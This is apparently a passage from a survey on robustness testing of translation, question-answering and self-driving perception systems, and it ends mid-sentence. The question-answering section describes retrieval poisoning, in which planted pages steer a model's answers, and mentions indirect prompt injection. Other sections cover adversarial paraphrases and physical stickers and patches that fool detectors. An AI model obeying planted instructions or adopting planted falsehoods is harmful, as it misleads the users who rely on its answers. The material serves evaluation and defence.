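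### Typing errors, from 2018 to 2025

Belinkov and Bisk showed in 2018 that the neural translation systems of the time translated text with typing noise poorly. They took talks in French, German and Czech and swapped or shuffled letters, replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, or inserted spelling errors that people had made. When the systems translated the altered text into English, BLEU fell steeply, even though people can still read such text. Training on noisy sentences helped, but mostly against the kind of noise used in training, much as with image corruptions.

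The same year, Michel and Neubig published MTNT, a test set of Reddit comments with translations between English and French and between English and Japanese. The comments mix misspellings, slang, emoji and incomplete sentences. This makes them more realistic than text with artificial noise, but it also makes it harder to tell which feature caused an error.

Translation systems have since become much more robust. Peters and Martins (2025) found that large multilingual models and language models lost far less quality under noise than older systems, although the developers of the open models had not used any technique designed for robustness. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) cites Peters and Martins' finding that GPT-3.5 translated surprisingly well when 10% to 100% of the input tokens contained artificial typing errors.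 A likely reason is that the web pages in the training data are full of such errors.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. Its program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors in 12 languages. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on that language's keyboard, adds or omits a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It picks longer words more often. In all but one of the languages, people found the results significantly more natural than random letter errors. The table shows the translation scores of a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The scores are comparable only with one another.

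| Errors per 100 words | Random letter errors | MulTypo | Taken from Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| 40 | 30.2 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 22.5 |

At the rate closest to ordinary careless typing, the kind of error made no difference. At 70 errors per 100 words, the model translated text with human-like errors much better than text with random ones, as one would expect if its training data contained similar errors. The Wikipedia column shows a drop even though those errors are real, but part of that drop is not a loss of robustness, because some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with another of different meaning, which changes the correct translation.

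Across 18 open models, typing errors harmed translation from English less than translation into English. The errors are in the source text, so a model translating from English has to interpret misspelt English, which is abundant in its training data, while a model translating into English may have to interpret misspelt Armenian or Georgian. Across translation and four other kinds of test combined, 10 errors per 100 words lowered the Gemma models' scores by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, but by only 1.5% in German, and English scores rose slightly. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and MulTypo imitates typing on physical keyboards, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems or about phones with autocorrect.

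### Is slang an error?

Unlike a misspelling, "gooooaaalll" is not plainly a mistake, so a translator could write the ordinary word for "goal" or stretch the word in the other language too. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the instructions given to translators for four test sets of social media text. All four sets of instructions said to correct grammar and spelling, but they differed on stretched words, capitals, abbreviations and self-censored swearing. The test set that standardised most shared only five of twelve rules with the one that standardised least, in which the French "ouiii" becomes "yesss".

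A system that tidies everything up will therefore look robust on one test set and fragile on another. When Nishimwe and colleagues put a test set's own rules into the prompts of three language models, the models' scores improved. A company that translates customer complaints may want standard text, while one that studies the mood of football fans needs stretched vowels kept. Bolding and colleagues (2023) held that a good system turns noisy input into clean output, so they had GPT-4 clean up the translations in MTNT. The original MTNT comes with no description of the instructions its translators received, so a low score on it is hard to interpret.

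### Extra text and the wrong language

Language models sometimes output something besides the translation, which older translation systems seldom did. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested 12 open models on 66,000 sentences in 22 language pairs and used a simple program to find outputs that contained explanations or were in the wrong language.

| Model | Prompt gives only the language names | "Translate the following" | "… and only output the target text" |
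|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.7% | not run | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| T5Gemma-XL | 46.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Adding one phrase to the prompt removes most of the problem. The remaining 3% or so is nearly the same for several unrelated models and may partly be false alarms, because the program searches for words such as "explanation" that can also appear in a genuine translation. T5Gemma's failures look real, because it answered in the wrong language 14.2% of the time even with the strict prompt.

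Such extras distort automatic scores. If a perfect ten-word translation comes with a 30-word explanation that shares nothing with the reference, its BLEU score falls from 100 to 22. They also cause problems for any product that pastes the output into a web page. Removing them afterwards is difficult. The best of three methods recovered exactly the right text from only 52% of 1,100 real noisy outputs, though this strict measure also counts harmless rewording as an error. Another method altered about 40% of the translations that were already clean.

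To test how errors in the user's instruction affect translation, Schmidtová and colleagues misspelt the prompt for six models in three language pairs and left the source text unchanged. The models more often added text or used the wrong language, but the translations remained about as good. The choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors in it.

Some languages remain hard to translate even with clean input and a strict prompt. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 systems on the same 22 language pairs. COMET scores were lower for pairs without English and dropped clearly for most language models on Arabic to Hebrew, English to Tamil and Khmer to English. They also measured the share of a model's token vocabulary that a language uses. Arabic, for example, uses 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one Qwen model, or 1.6%.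 A higher share was associated with a markedly higher score for all but one of the language models. If COMET's scale shifts between languages, as *XQ-MEval* suggests, the metric may explain some of the gap between pairs, but probably not all of it.

### Fluent but unfaithful

Lavie and colleagues illustrate their task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which means "We don't speak Italian", and the output "I don't speak Spanish!" The output is faultless English, so a reader who knows no Italian has no reason to suspect that "we" has become "I" and Italian has become Spanish. Older systems often made grammatical mistakes that warned readers the translation might be wrong.

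These errors are common in ordinary use. The Hunyuan team analysed 5,000 translations of real-world text by its previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% and an omission or addition in 21.2%. *Hy-MT3* reports that the new model reduces omissions and additions by 74%, which would leave them in between 5% and 6% of translations. Two language models did the judging, so the figures don't count errors that both tend to miss. Not all these errors are severe, but a missing clause in a contract is serious even if it is rare.

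### When the dictionary is wrong

Some systems look up difficult expressions and add what they find to the prompt, which helps when the entry is right. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wrong entries, using 200 idioms in each of ten translation directions. For the Finnish idiom "kankkulan kaivoon" ("down the drain"), for example, the models received no help, the correct meaning, a literal translation ("to Kankkula's well"), a distorted literal translation ("to Kankkula's house") or the opposite meaning ("to good use"). GPT-4o-mini rated each output from 0 to 3 for how faithfully it conveyed the idiom. On Finnish idioms, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 for COMET.

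| Help in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct meaning | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Literal translation | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Distorted literal translation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Written-out reasoning made the problem worse. The entry was often described in the reasoning as not fitting the sentence, but still appeared in the translation. Qwen2.5-7B also assigned higher probabilities to its wrong translations than to those it produced without help, so a confidence-based filter would not remove them.

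Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that paired misleading dictionary entries with correct translations. For French idioms, its score rose from 0.7 to 1.8 when the prompt gave the opposite meaning, but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 when the prompt gave the correct one. For Hindi, the score rose from 0.3 to 0.8 and fell from 2.1 to 1.7. After training, the model relied less on the dictionary even when the entries were correct, so whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often entries are wrong. The opposite meanings were a deliberate worst case. Literal translations, which are probably a more common mistake, did little harm.

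### Attacks that must keep the meaning

An adversary looks for the small edit to the source text that most damages its translation. If they have access to the network, they can use the gradient to find which letters or words have the most influence, as with pixels in an image. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) attacked character-based systems this way. Some of their attacks aimed to remove or change a particular word in the translation.

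Editing only a few words can change the correct translation of a sentence, whereas a small limit on pixel changes keeps the correct output for an image the same. For example, replacing "tall" with "short" should change the translation. If the tester scores the new output against the old reference, a faithful translation of the edited sentence counts as a successful attack.

Michel, Li and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2019. Let $s$ be the similarity between the original and the altered source, from 0 to 1, and $d$ the relative drop in the quality of the translation. An attack succeeds only if

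$$s+d>1$$

so that the translation loses more than the source did. Suppose an edit leaves the source 90% similar and lowers the translation's score from 60 to 45. The drop is 25%, the sum is 1.15, and the attack counts. If the source is only 60% similar and the score drops by 30%, the sum is 0.9, and the damage may simply reflect the changed source.

The test is reliable only if its similarity measure detects changes in meaning. Michel and colleagues found that chrF matched people's judgements of meaning better than the alternatives they tried, but deleting "not" from the sentence about the door still leaves a chrF similarity of 0.89. If a system translates the altered instruction correctly, the test counts an error once the system's score against the old reference falls by more than about 11%. Allowing only typing errors, or only listed synonyms as in certified word substitution, excludes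 many such cases, but a typing error can still turn "ship" into "shop". Paraphrased questions pose the same problem for tests of question answering. Someone who knows the source language therefore has to read the altered sentences, and such readers are hard to find for Fongbe or Khmer.

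## How is the robustness of question answering tested?

Testers change something that should not affect the answer, such as the wording of a question, and check whether the system still answers correctly. They also make changes that should affect the answer, such as deleting the relevant sentence from a document, and check whether the system's response changes. Some systems answer from a passage supplied with the question, and others from what the network learned in training. Many products combine the two by searching for documents first.

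### Scoring an answer

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score. For answers in free text, the older metrics compare words. Exact match gives 1 if the answer and a reference are identical once a program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

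$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "two tablets per day". The wrong answer "four tablets per day" shares three of its four words with the reference, so its F1 is 75%. The answer "2 tablets daily" is correct but shares only "tablets", so $P$ is 1/3, $R$ is 1/4 and F1 is 29%. Exact match gives both answers zero.

Many testers therefore ask a language model whether the answer and the reference mean the same. A good grader accepts "2 tablets daily", but graders also make mistakes. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, warn that such graders may favour models whose design or training data is similar to their own. Even unbiased errors do more harm in robustness tests than in ordinary ones, because robustness tests often require several correct answers in a row. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct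 answers at random, a perfect system scores 98% on single questions. On sets of five rewordings, it appears to fail at least once for 9.6% of questions, since $0.98^5$ is 0.904.

### Distracting sentences

The best-known early test used SQuAD, a 2016 collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of text from its passage. In 2017 Jia and Liang added to the end of each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about when the Alpine tunnel opened, for example, the new sentence might give the opening date of a Pacific tunnel. The average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%. When Jia and Liang also allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average of four systems fell to 7%.

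Those systems are long obsolete, but the experiment showed how they had scored so well. In an ordinary SQuAD passage, the sentence that shares the most words with the question usually contains the answer, so a system could do well by matching words.

### Missing answers, changed answers and simple skills

Distractors test whether a system picks the wrong sentence when the right one is also present, while unanswerable questions test whether it recognises that the passage contains no answer. In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, written so that the passage seems to answer them. Systems got credit on these only for returning no answer. A strong system with an F1 of 86% on the original questions scored 66% on the enlarged set.

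Contrast sets test whether a system reacts to small edits that change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make such edits to test items, for instance by turning "the ferry leaves after the concert" into "the ferry leaves before the concert". A system that answers "yes" to everything passes every test of rewording but fails on a contrast set. On ten datasets, scores on the edited items were up to 25% lower than on the originals.

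CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, is modeled on software testing. The tester lists abilities such as handling negation or the order of events, then writes templates that generate hundreds of simple questions for each. Some templates check a basic skill directly, some make a change that should not affect the answer, and others make a change that should move the output in a known direction. A model that had outscored people on SQuAD failed most questions of the type "Ann is not a nurse. Ben is. Who is a nurse?" An average score would not have identified that weakness. However, the templates cover only the abilities the tester thought of.

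### The same question in other words

Most benchmarks contain a single wording of each question, written by hand. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a score therefore mixes a model's ability with its response to that wording.

Average accuracy over several wordings does not measure how often a model answers a question correctly in all of them. A model that scores 90% on each of five wordings could answer anywhere from 50% to 90% of questions correctly in all five. The figure is 90% if the errors always fall on the same tenth of the questions, 50% if each wording causes errors on a different tenth, and 59% ($0.9^5$) if the errors are independent. To find the figure, the tester has to match up the answers question by question, as in the paired evaluation of pictures.

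Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on paraphrased questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions and left the answer options unchanged. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six versions of 70% to 85% of the questions. Most models also scored worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording. On MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects, 28 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the original benchmarks are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will be right.

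Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), but among larger models they were more accurate (+0.79). Six of the weakest models may explain the negative correlation. Their scores are almost identical on all six benchmarks and average 24%, which is what a model would get by choosing the same option number every time.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the paraphrases, which people have not yet fully checked. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment naturally, which could change the questions in HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, where the task is to choose the best ending for an unfinished passage.

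An adversary would choose the wording that does the most damage. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) imitates this by training a small language model to write paraphrases that make other models answer wrongly. Training rewarded paraphrases that kept the question's meaning, differed from the model's other attempts and led to a wrong answer. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the meaning was kept and whether the answers were correct. The table shows how often at least one of five paraphrases led to a wrong answer, counting only questions that the tested model had first answered correctly.

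| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.2% | 81.9% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.4% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 17.6% | 14.6% |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, failed far less often than the others, but its failure rates are still high for questions it had just answered correctly. These rates probably overstate the effect of wording. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers would by itself produce a failure rate of nearly 10%, and some of the first answers were presumably lucky guesses that the model would not have repeated even for the identical question.

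### Typing errors and altered options

Ordinary typing errors do much less harm. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (October 2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues tested six open models on French text with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard errors. They made two altered versions of each of 4,200 items from seven tasks, including reading comprehension and mathematics. The second version had all the errors of the first and at least one more. Accuracy fell by between 0.63 and 1.79 percentage points when about 5% of words had missing apostrophes or about 10% had either of the other two kinds of error. Only two of the six losses were statistically significant. Keyboard errors did the most damage, and larger models lost less accuracy within each of the two model families.

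Even when the average loss is small, a model can make absurd errors on individual questions. One question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and again by 10. Qwen3-14B answered 300 until enough accents were removed from the text, then chose a different option, although the numbers had not changed.

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested models with heavier noise, putting errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in English questions. The largest fall on MMLU was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini. They found no clear link between robustness and size among the models, which had up to 14 billion parameters and came from several families with different training data. On the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, two versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model did slightly better with noise than without. Their scores, like those of weak translation systems, had little room to fall.

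Changing the options had a larger effect. When Kodavali and Singh replaced the correct option with "None of these", accuracy fell substantially on every benchmark except MuSR. This change also makes the question harder, although they describe it as a perturbation. Somebody who remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia can pick it from a list immediately, but has to rule out every other option before choosing "None of these". Accuracy rose on MuSR, apparently because the models tend to choose "None of these" when there are only two or three options.

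### Does robustness follow from competence?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that most of these results come from testing models on questions that are too hard for them. They say that a model that has mastered a task will give the same answer however the question is presented, and that robustness needs little separate attention.

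One study tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to be classified as positive or negative to graduate-level science. Each example appeared in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output and stray characters. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agreed, whether or not they were right. Across model-dataset pairs, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On the film reviews, every model had an accuracy of 95% to 97% and gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for 81% to 94% of reviews.

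High accuracy alone produces some agreement, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared these figures with a random baseline, in which a model with accuracy $a$ has chance $a$ of being right in each configuration, independently of the others. The probability that all 24 answers are right is then $a^{24}$, which is 38% for an accuracy of 96%. For the film reviews, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, well below the observed agreement.

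The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model always classifies 92% of the reviews correctly and picks one of two answers at random for the other 8%. Its accuracy is 96%, and its answers agree across rewordings for about 92% of reviews, even though it has no special ability to handle changes of wording. Beating the baseline therefore shows that errors are concentrated on certain questions. An owner could use this to find those questions and send them to a person, but it is a weaker finding than a general resistance to rewording.

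The argument would be doubtful if models with equal accuracy on a task differed widely in consistency, or if a model mastered a task and still changed its answers often. There is some evidence that equally accurate models differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the larger and smaller versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger gave the same answer in all configurations for 78% of examples and the smaller for 56%. The weak but consistent models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues are also exceptions to the pattern, though they had not mastered any task. GPT-5's results support the argument, because it failed least on adversarial paraphrases in the dataset where it was most accurate, and most where it was least accurate.

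Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Even on the easiest dataset, 6% to 19% of reviews received different answers in different configurations. That inconsistency may be acceptable for sorting film reviews, but probably not for sorting patients' messages by urgency. The study also left out closed models and deliberate attacks.

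### When the documents mislead

A system that searches for documents before answering can use facts newer than its training data, but its answer then depends on pages that perhaps nobody has checked. Testers measure this dependence by asking each question without a document, with a correct document, and with a misleading one.

Irrelevant documents can make a model guess when it would otherwise decline to answer. Joren and colleagues (2025) sorted retrieved passages by whether they contained enough information to answer the question. Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passage and 66.1% with an insufficient one, largely because it declined less often.

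Language models often accept false information from a document even when they would have answered correctly without it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered the key fact in passages that answered more than 1,200 questions on topics such as drug doses and Olympic records. When six leading models of the time had the right answer on their own, they still adopted the false one from the passage in over 60% of cases. The further a false value was from the truth, the less often they adopted it.

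An outdated page is harder to recognise because it was once correct and may differ from the current page only in its date. Ouyang and colleagues (2025) found that such pages lowered accuracy even when the search had also returned the current version. Training a model to discount documents is a poor remedy because it would also ignore corrections, much as the translation model in the previous section learned to ignore its dictionary.

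An adversary may write documents to mislead a question answering system. In the usual threat model, the adversary can publish or edit pages that the system may search, such as a wiki article or a product review, but cannot alter the network or the user's question. A planted page has to rank high in the search for that question and then cause the model to give the adversary's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five such texts per question to a collection of millions and obtained the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection because the system reads only the few texts that best match the question.

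The planted text can also contain instructions to the model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) that, according to Google, the success rate of such attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, its October 2026 model, has fallen to 0%. As with defended image classifiers, this figure covers only the attacks the testers tried. It is also weak evidence of robustness to planted falsehoods, which need not contain any instruction.

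### How often do models guess?

A model that has no document to draw on and lacks the answer can either admit this or guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark for this behavior, run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the current one has 3,000, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The prompt quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) instructs the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

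Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{abstentions}}$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and declined questions. It leaves out correct answers, so it differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose one model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 240 wrong, and declines the other 160. Its hallucination rate is 240/400, or 60%. Another model gets 100 right and 90 wrong and declines 810, for a rate of 10%. Yet 29% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 47% of the second's.

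The table shows the rates for recent models, with the OpenAI models at their maximum effort setting. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the October figures from Huxiu, and the November figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
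| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra does not answer correctly, it guesses more often than it declines, while Gemini 4 Carbon declines about nine times in ten. The difference is not due to a lack of knowledge in either model, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the benchmark in November and Gemini 4 Carbon led it in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

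A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate. In the firm's *All evaluations*, the lowest rate is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy there, 67%. The benchmark's overall index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, and Fable 5.1 scored 43 out of 100. These figures imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only 9%, a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. Guessing raises the expected score on this index only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas under plain accuracy, which most benchmarks report, a wrong guess scores no worse than an abstention.

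These tests measure recall without a search tool, so they do not predict how often a product that searches the web will be wrong. Rates from different publishers are also not comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. The two publishers must be measuring different things, although both call the result a hallucination rate.

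## How is a self-driving system tested before it carries passengers?

Developers test the parts of the system on recorded data, then the driving software in simulation, and finally the car on roads with a safety driver who can take over. *TreeIRL* (2025) describes this sequence for one planner. A fast simulator that ran only the planner helped tune it and rule out weak versions. A slower simulator then ran the full driving software with realistic vehicle physics, which can expose faults in how the parts work together. On the road, a test engineer monitored the system alongside the safety driver.

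### From sensors to steering

A conventional system works in stages. Cameras record colour images, lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed. Detection software turns this data into a list of objects, each with a box, a category and a speed. Prediction software estimates where each object will go, the planner chooses a path, and the controller turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. If the detection software places a cyclist two metres too far to the left, every later stage works from the wrong position. Many newer systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a single trained network takes in sensor data and outputs the path.

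The operational design domain (ODD) determines which tests are relevant. Suppose a company limits its cars to the streets of one city, at up to 60 km/h and never in snow. A detector that fails in a blizzard can still be acceptable, but the car must detect when snow starts and stop safely or hand over to a driver. The company therefore also has to test conditions at the edge of the domain, such as the first minutes of sleet.

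### Scoring a detector

Testers compare each predicted box with the true one, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a car measures 4 by 2 metres from above. If the predicted box has the right size but lies one metre too far forward, the boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. If it lies one metre too far to the side, the IoU is 4/12, or 0.33. With the common threshold of 0.5, the first box counts as a detection and the second as an error.

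The detector gives each box a confidence score. As the tester lowers the confidence required, the detector finds more of the true objects (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of its boxes is correct (lower precision). Average precision is the mean precision over a range of recall levels. The KITTI driving benchmark uses 40 levels, according to *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026). Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over object categories.

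nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU. Its detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors $e_i$, for position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

$$\mathrm{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\mathrm{mAP}+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_i)\big)\Big]$$

*MambaFusion* (2026) lists a mean average precision (mAP) of 72.0% for a detector called CMT, along with five error values of 0.279, 0.235, 0.308, 0.259 and 0.112. Together, these give a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 74.1%.

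None of these metrics accounts for danger. If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and 1,000 cars, one miss lowers the recall for its category by 0.1 percentage points, whether the detector missed a child stepping off the kerb or a parked car behind the vehicle. The timing of misses does not affect the score either. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so missing one pedestrian for five seconds lowers recall as much as missing ten pedestrians for a single frame each.

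### Bad weather, broken sensors and misalignment

Researchers usually use software to add faults and weather effects to clean recordings, as with ImageNet-C. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) did this to test BEVFusion-MIT, a detector that merges camera and lidar data into a view from above. The table compares its mAP on nuScenes with that of a version they redesigned to cope with faults.

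| Condition | BEVFusion-MIT | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| All cameras lost | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Lidar reduced from 32 beams to 4 | 41.2% | 46.9% |
| Lidar lost | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| Darkest night setting | 62.1% | 63.6% |
| Heaviest fog | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Heaviest rain | 37.4% | 44.0% |
| Heaviest snow | 0.5% | 2.5% |

When the lidar failed, BEVFusion-MIT scored zero, although the cameras still worked and a detector that used only cameras scored 32.6%. It failed because it had always had lidar in training and had not learned to work from images alone. For the redesigned version, Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar data from a quarter of the training examples and the images from another quarter. The same training was not enough for the original design, which then scored 12.1% without lidar and only 56.1% with all its sensors.

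Neither version is usable in the heaviest simulated snow, but real snow may have different effects. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained detectors on clear, simulated-snow and real-snow lidar scans, tested them on real snow, and found the real scans most useful for training. However, *FogDrive* (2026) points out that sensors are hard to compare at equal severity in natural fog because nobody can set its density.

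A high score on clean data does not guarantee that a detector will cope with corrupted data. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six camera-lidar detectors under 16 kinds of corruption and measured how much of its clean nuScenes detection score (NDS) each one kept. The averages ranged from 55% to 67%. Is-Fusion had the best clean score, 74.0%, but kept 62% of it, while CMT kept 67% of its 72.9%. Losing some of the cameras or some of the lidar echoes did little harm, but losing some of both at once did much more. The detectors performed about as well in fog with 150 metres of visibility as with 300, but much worse at 50, so a developer who stopped testing at 150 metres would wrongly conclude that fog hardly matters.

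A sensor can also work properly but point in the wrong direction. If a lidar is turned by an angle $\theta$, an object at distance $d$ appears about $d\tan\theta$ to one side. At 100 metres, an error of two degrees shifts the object's apparent position by 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) warn in *FlowCalib* that a self-driving car could then miss an obstacle in its own lane or brake for one in the next. They compared turning the lidar by three degrees with turning the camera by three degrees the other way. The misalignment between the two sensors was the same in both cases, but four detectors lost much more accuracy when the lidar was turned. Software that realigns the sensors by always correcting the lidar can therefore make detection worse when the camera has moved.

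*MambaFusion* reports that misaligning the cameras by one degree and ten centimetres, without a correction step, lowered its nuScenes detection score (NDS) from 73.2% to 67.9%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 73.2% figure is at least five points higher than the official NDS formula allows for the detection errors the paper lists.

### Objects altered to deceive

An attacker without access to the car's software can still alter what its cameras see. The changes can be large and obvious to people, unlike the tiny pixel changes used in standard image tests. In 2018 Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A research classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign recognition of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on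 a particular function, but overall success was much lower than the earlier papers suggested. A likely reason is that many of these cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding it for a few frames is not enough.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Liang, Luo and Yuan studied patterned patches that hide the person wearing them. They tested six detectors and five small vision-language models that locate objects named in a prompt. They counted a failure only if the model could still find the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body. The patches were optimised on ordinary photographs, then also tested on 999 street images from Waymo's public dataset. In the table, a "misplaced" box is one the model drew around the patch or somewhere else.

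| Model | Ordinary photos: no box | Ordinary photos: misplaced | Waymo: no box | Waymo: misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 72.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector with text prompt) | 49.4% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 39.7% |

On the street images, GDINO-Tiny and InternVL3-2B mostly stopped missing the person and instead put the box in the wrong place. Detectors with a fixed list of categories, such as YOLO11s, still mostly returned no box. Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous because later stages cannot distinguish them from correct ones, whereas a missing box signals a failure.

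The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. Every test image contained exactly one person, so an empty result was always wrong. On a road, an empty result is also correct when nobody is there, so only lidar or earlier frames could reveal a miss. Some misplaced boxes may also do little harm, because a box shifted sideways by half its width fails the test but still covers half the person. Liang and colleagues added the patches in software and had full access to each model, so the rates do not measure how a printed patch would affect a car. The InternVL3-2B rates also rest on only 305 of the Waymo images, because the model often failed to find the person even with the grey patch.

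### Replay and closed-loop simulation

A detector's score does not show how the car will drive. The cheapest test of driving is replay, also called open-loop testing. The planner receives a recorded drive, and the tester measures how far its proposed path lies from the one the human driver took. The proposals do not affect the recording, so if a planner drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb every second, each new frame puts the car back where the human drove and the error stays small. In closed-loop simulation, the planner's choices move the car, so the same drift leaves it a metre off course after ten seconds, with views that the planner's training may not have covered.

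Replay also penalises harmless choices and can miss dangerous ones. If the recorded driver went straight, a planner that moves into an empty left lane may deviate just as much as one that moves into a right lane with a car in it. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a simple network matched the best replay results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

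Many tests fall between the two. NAVSIM takes a single planned path, follows it for four seconds among recorded traffic that does not react, and scores the outcome by rules:

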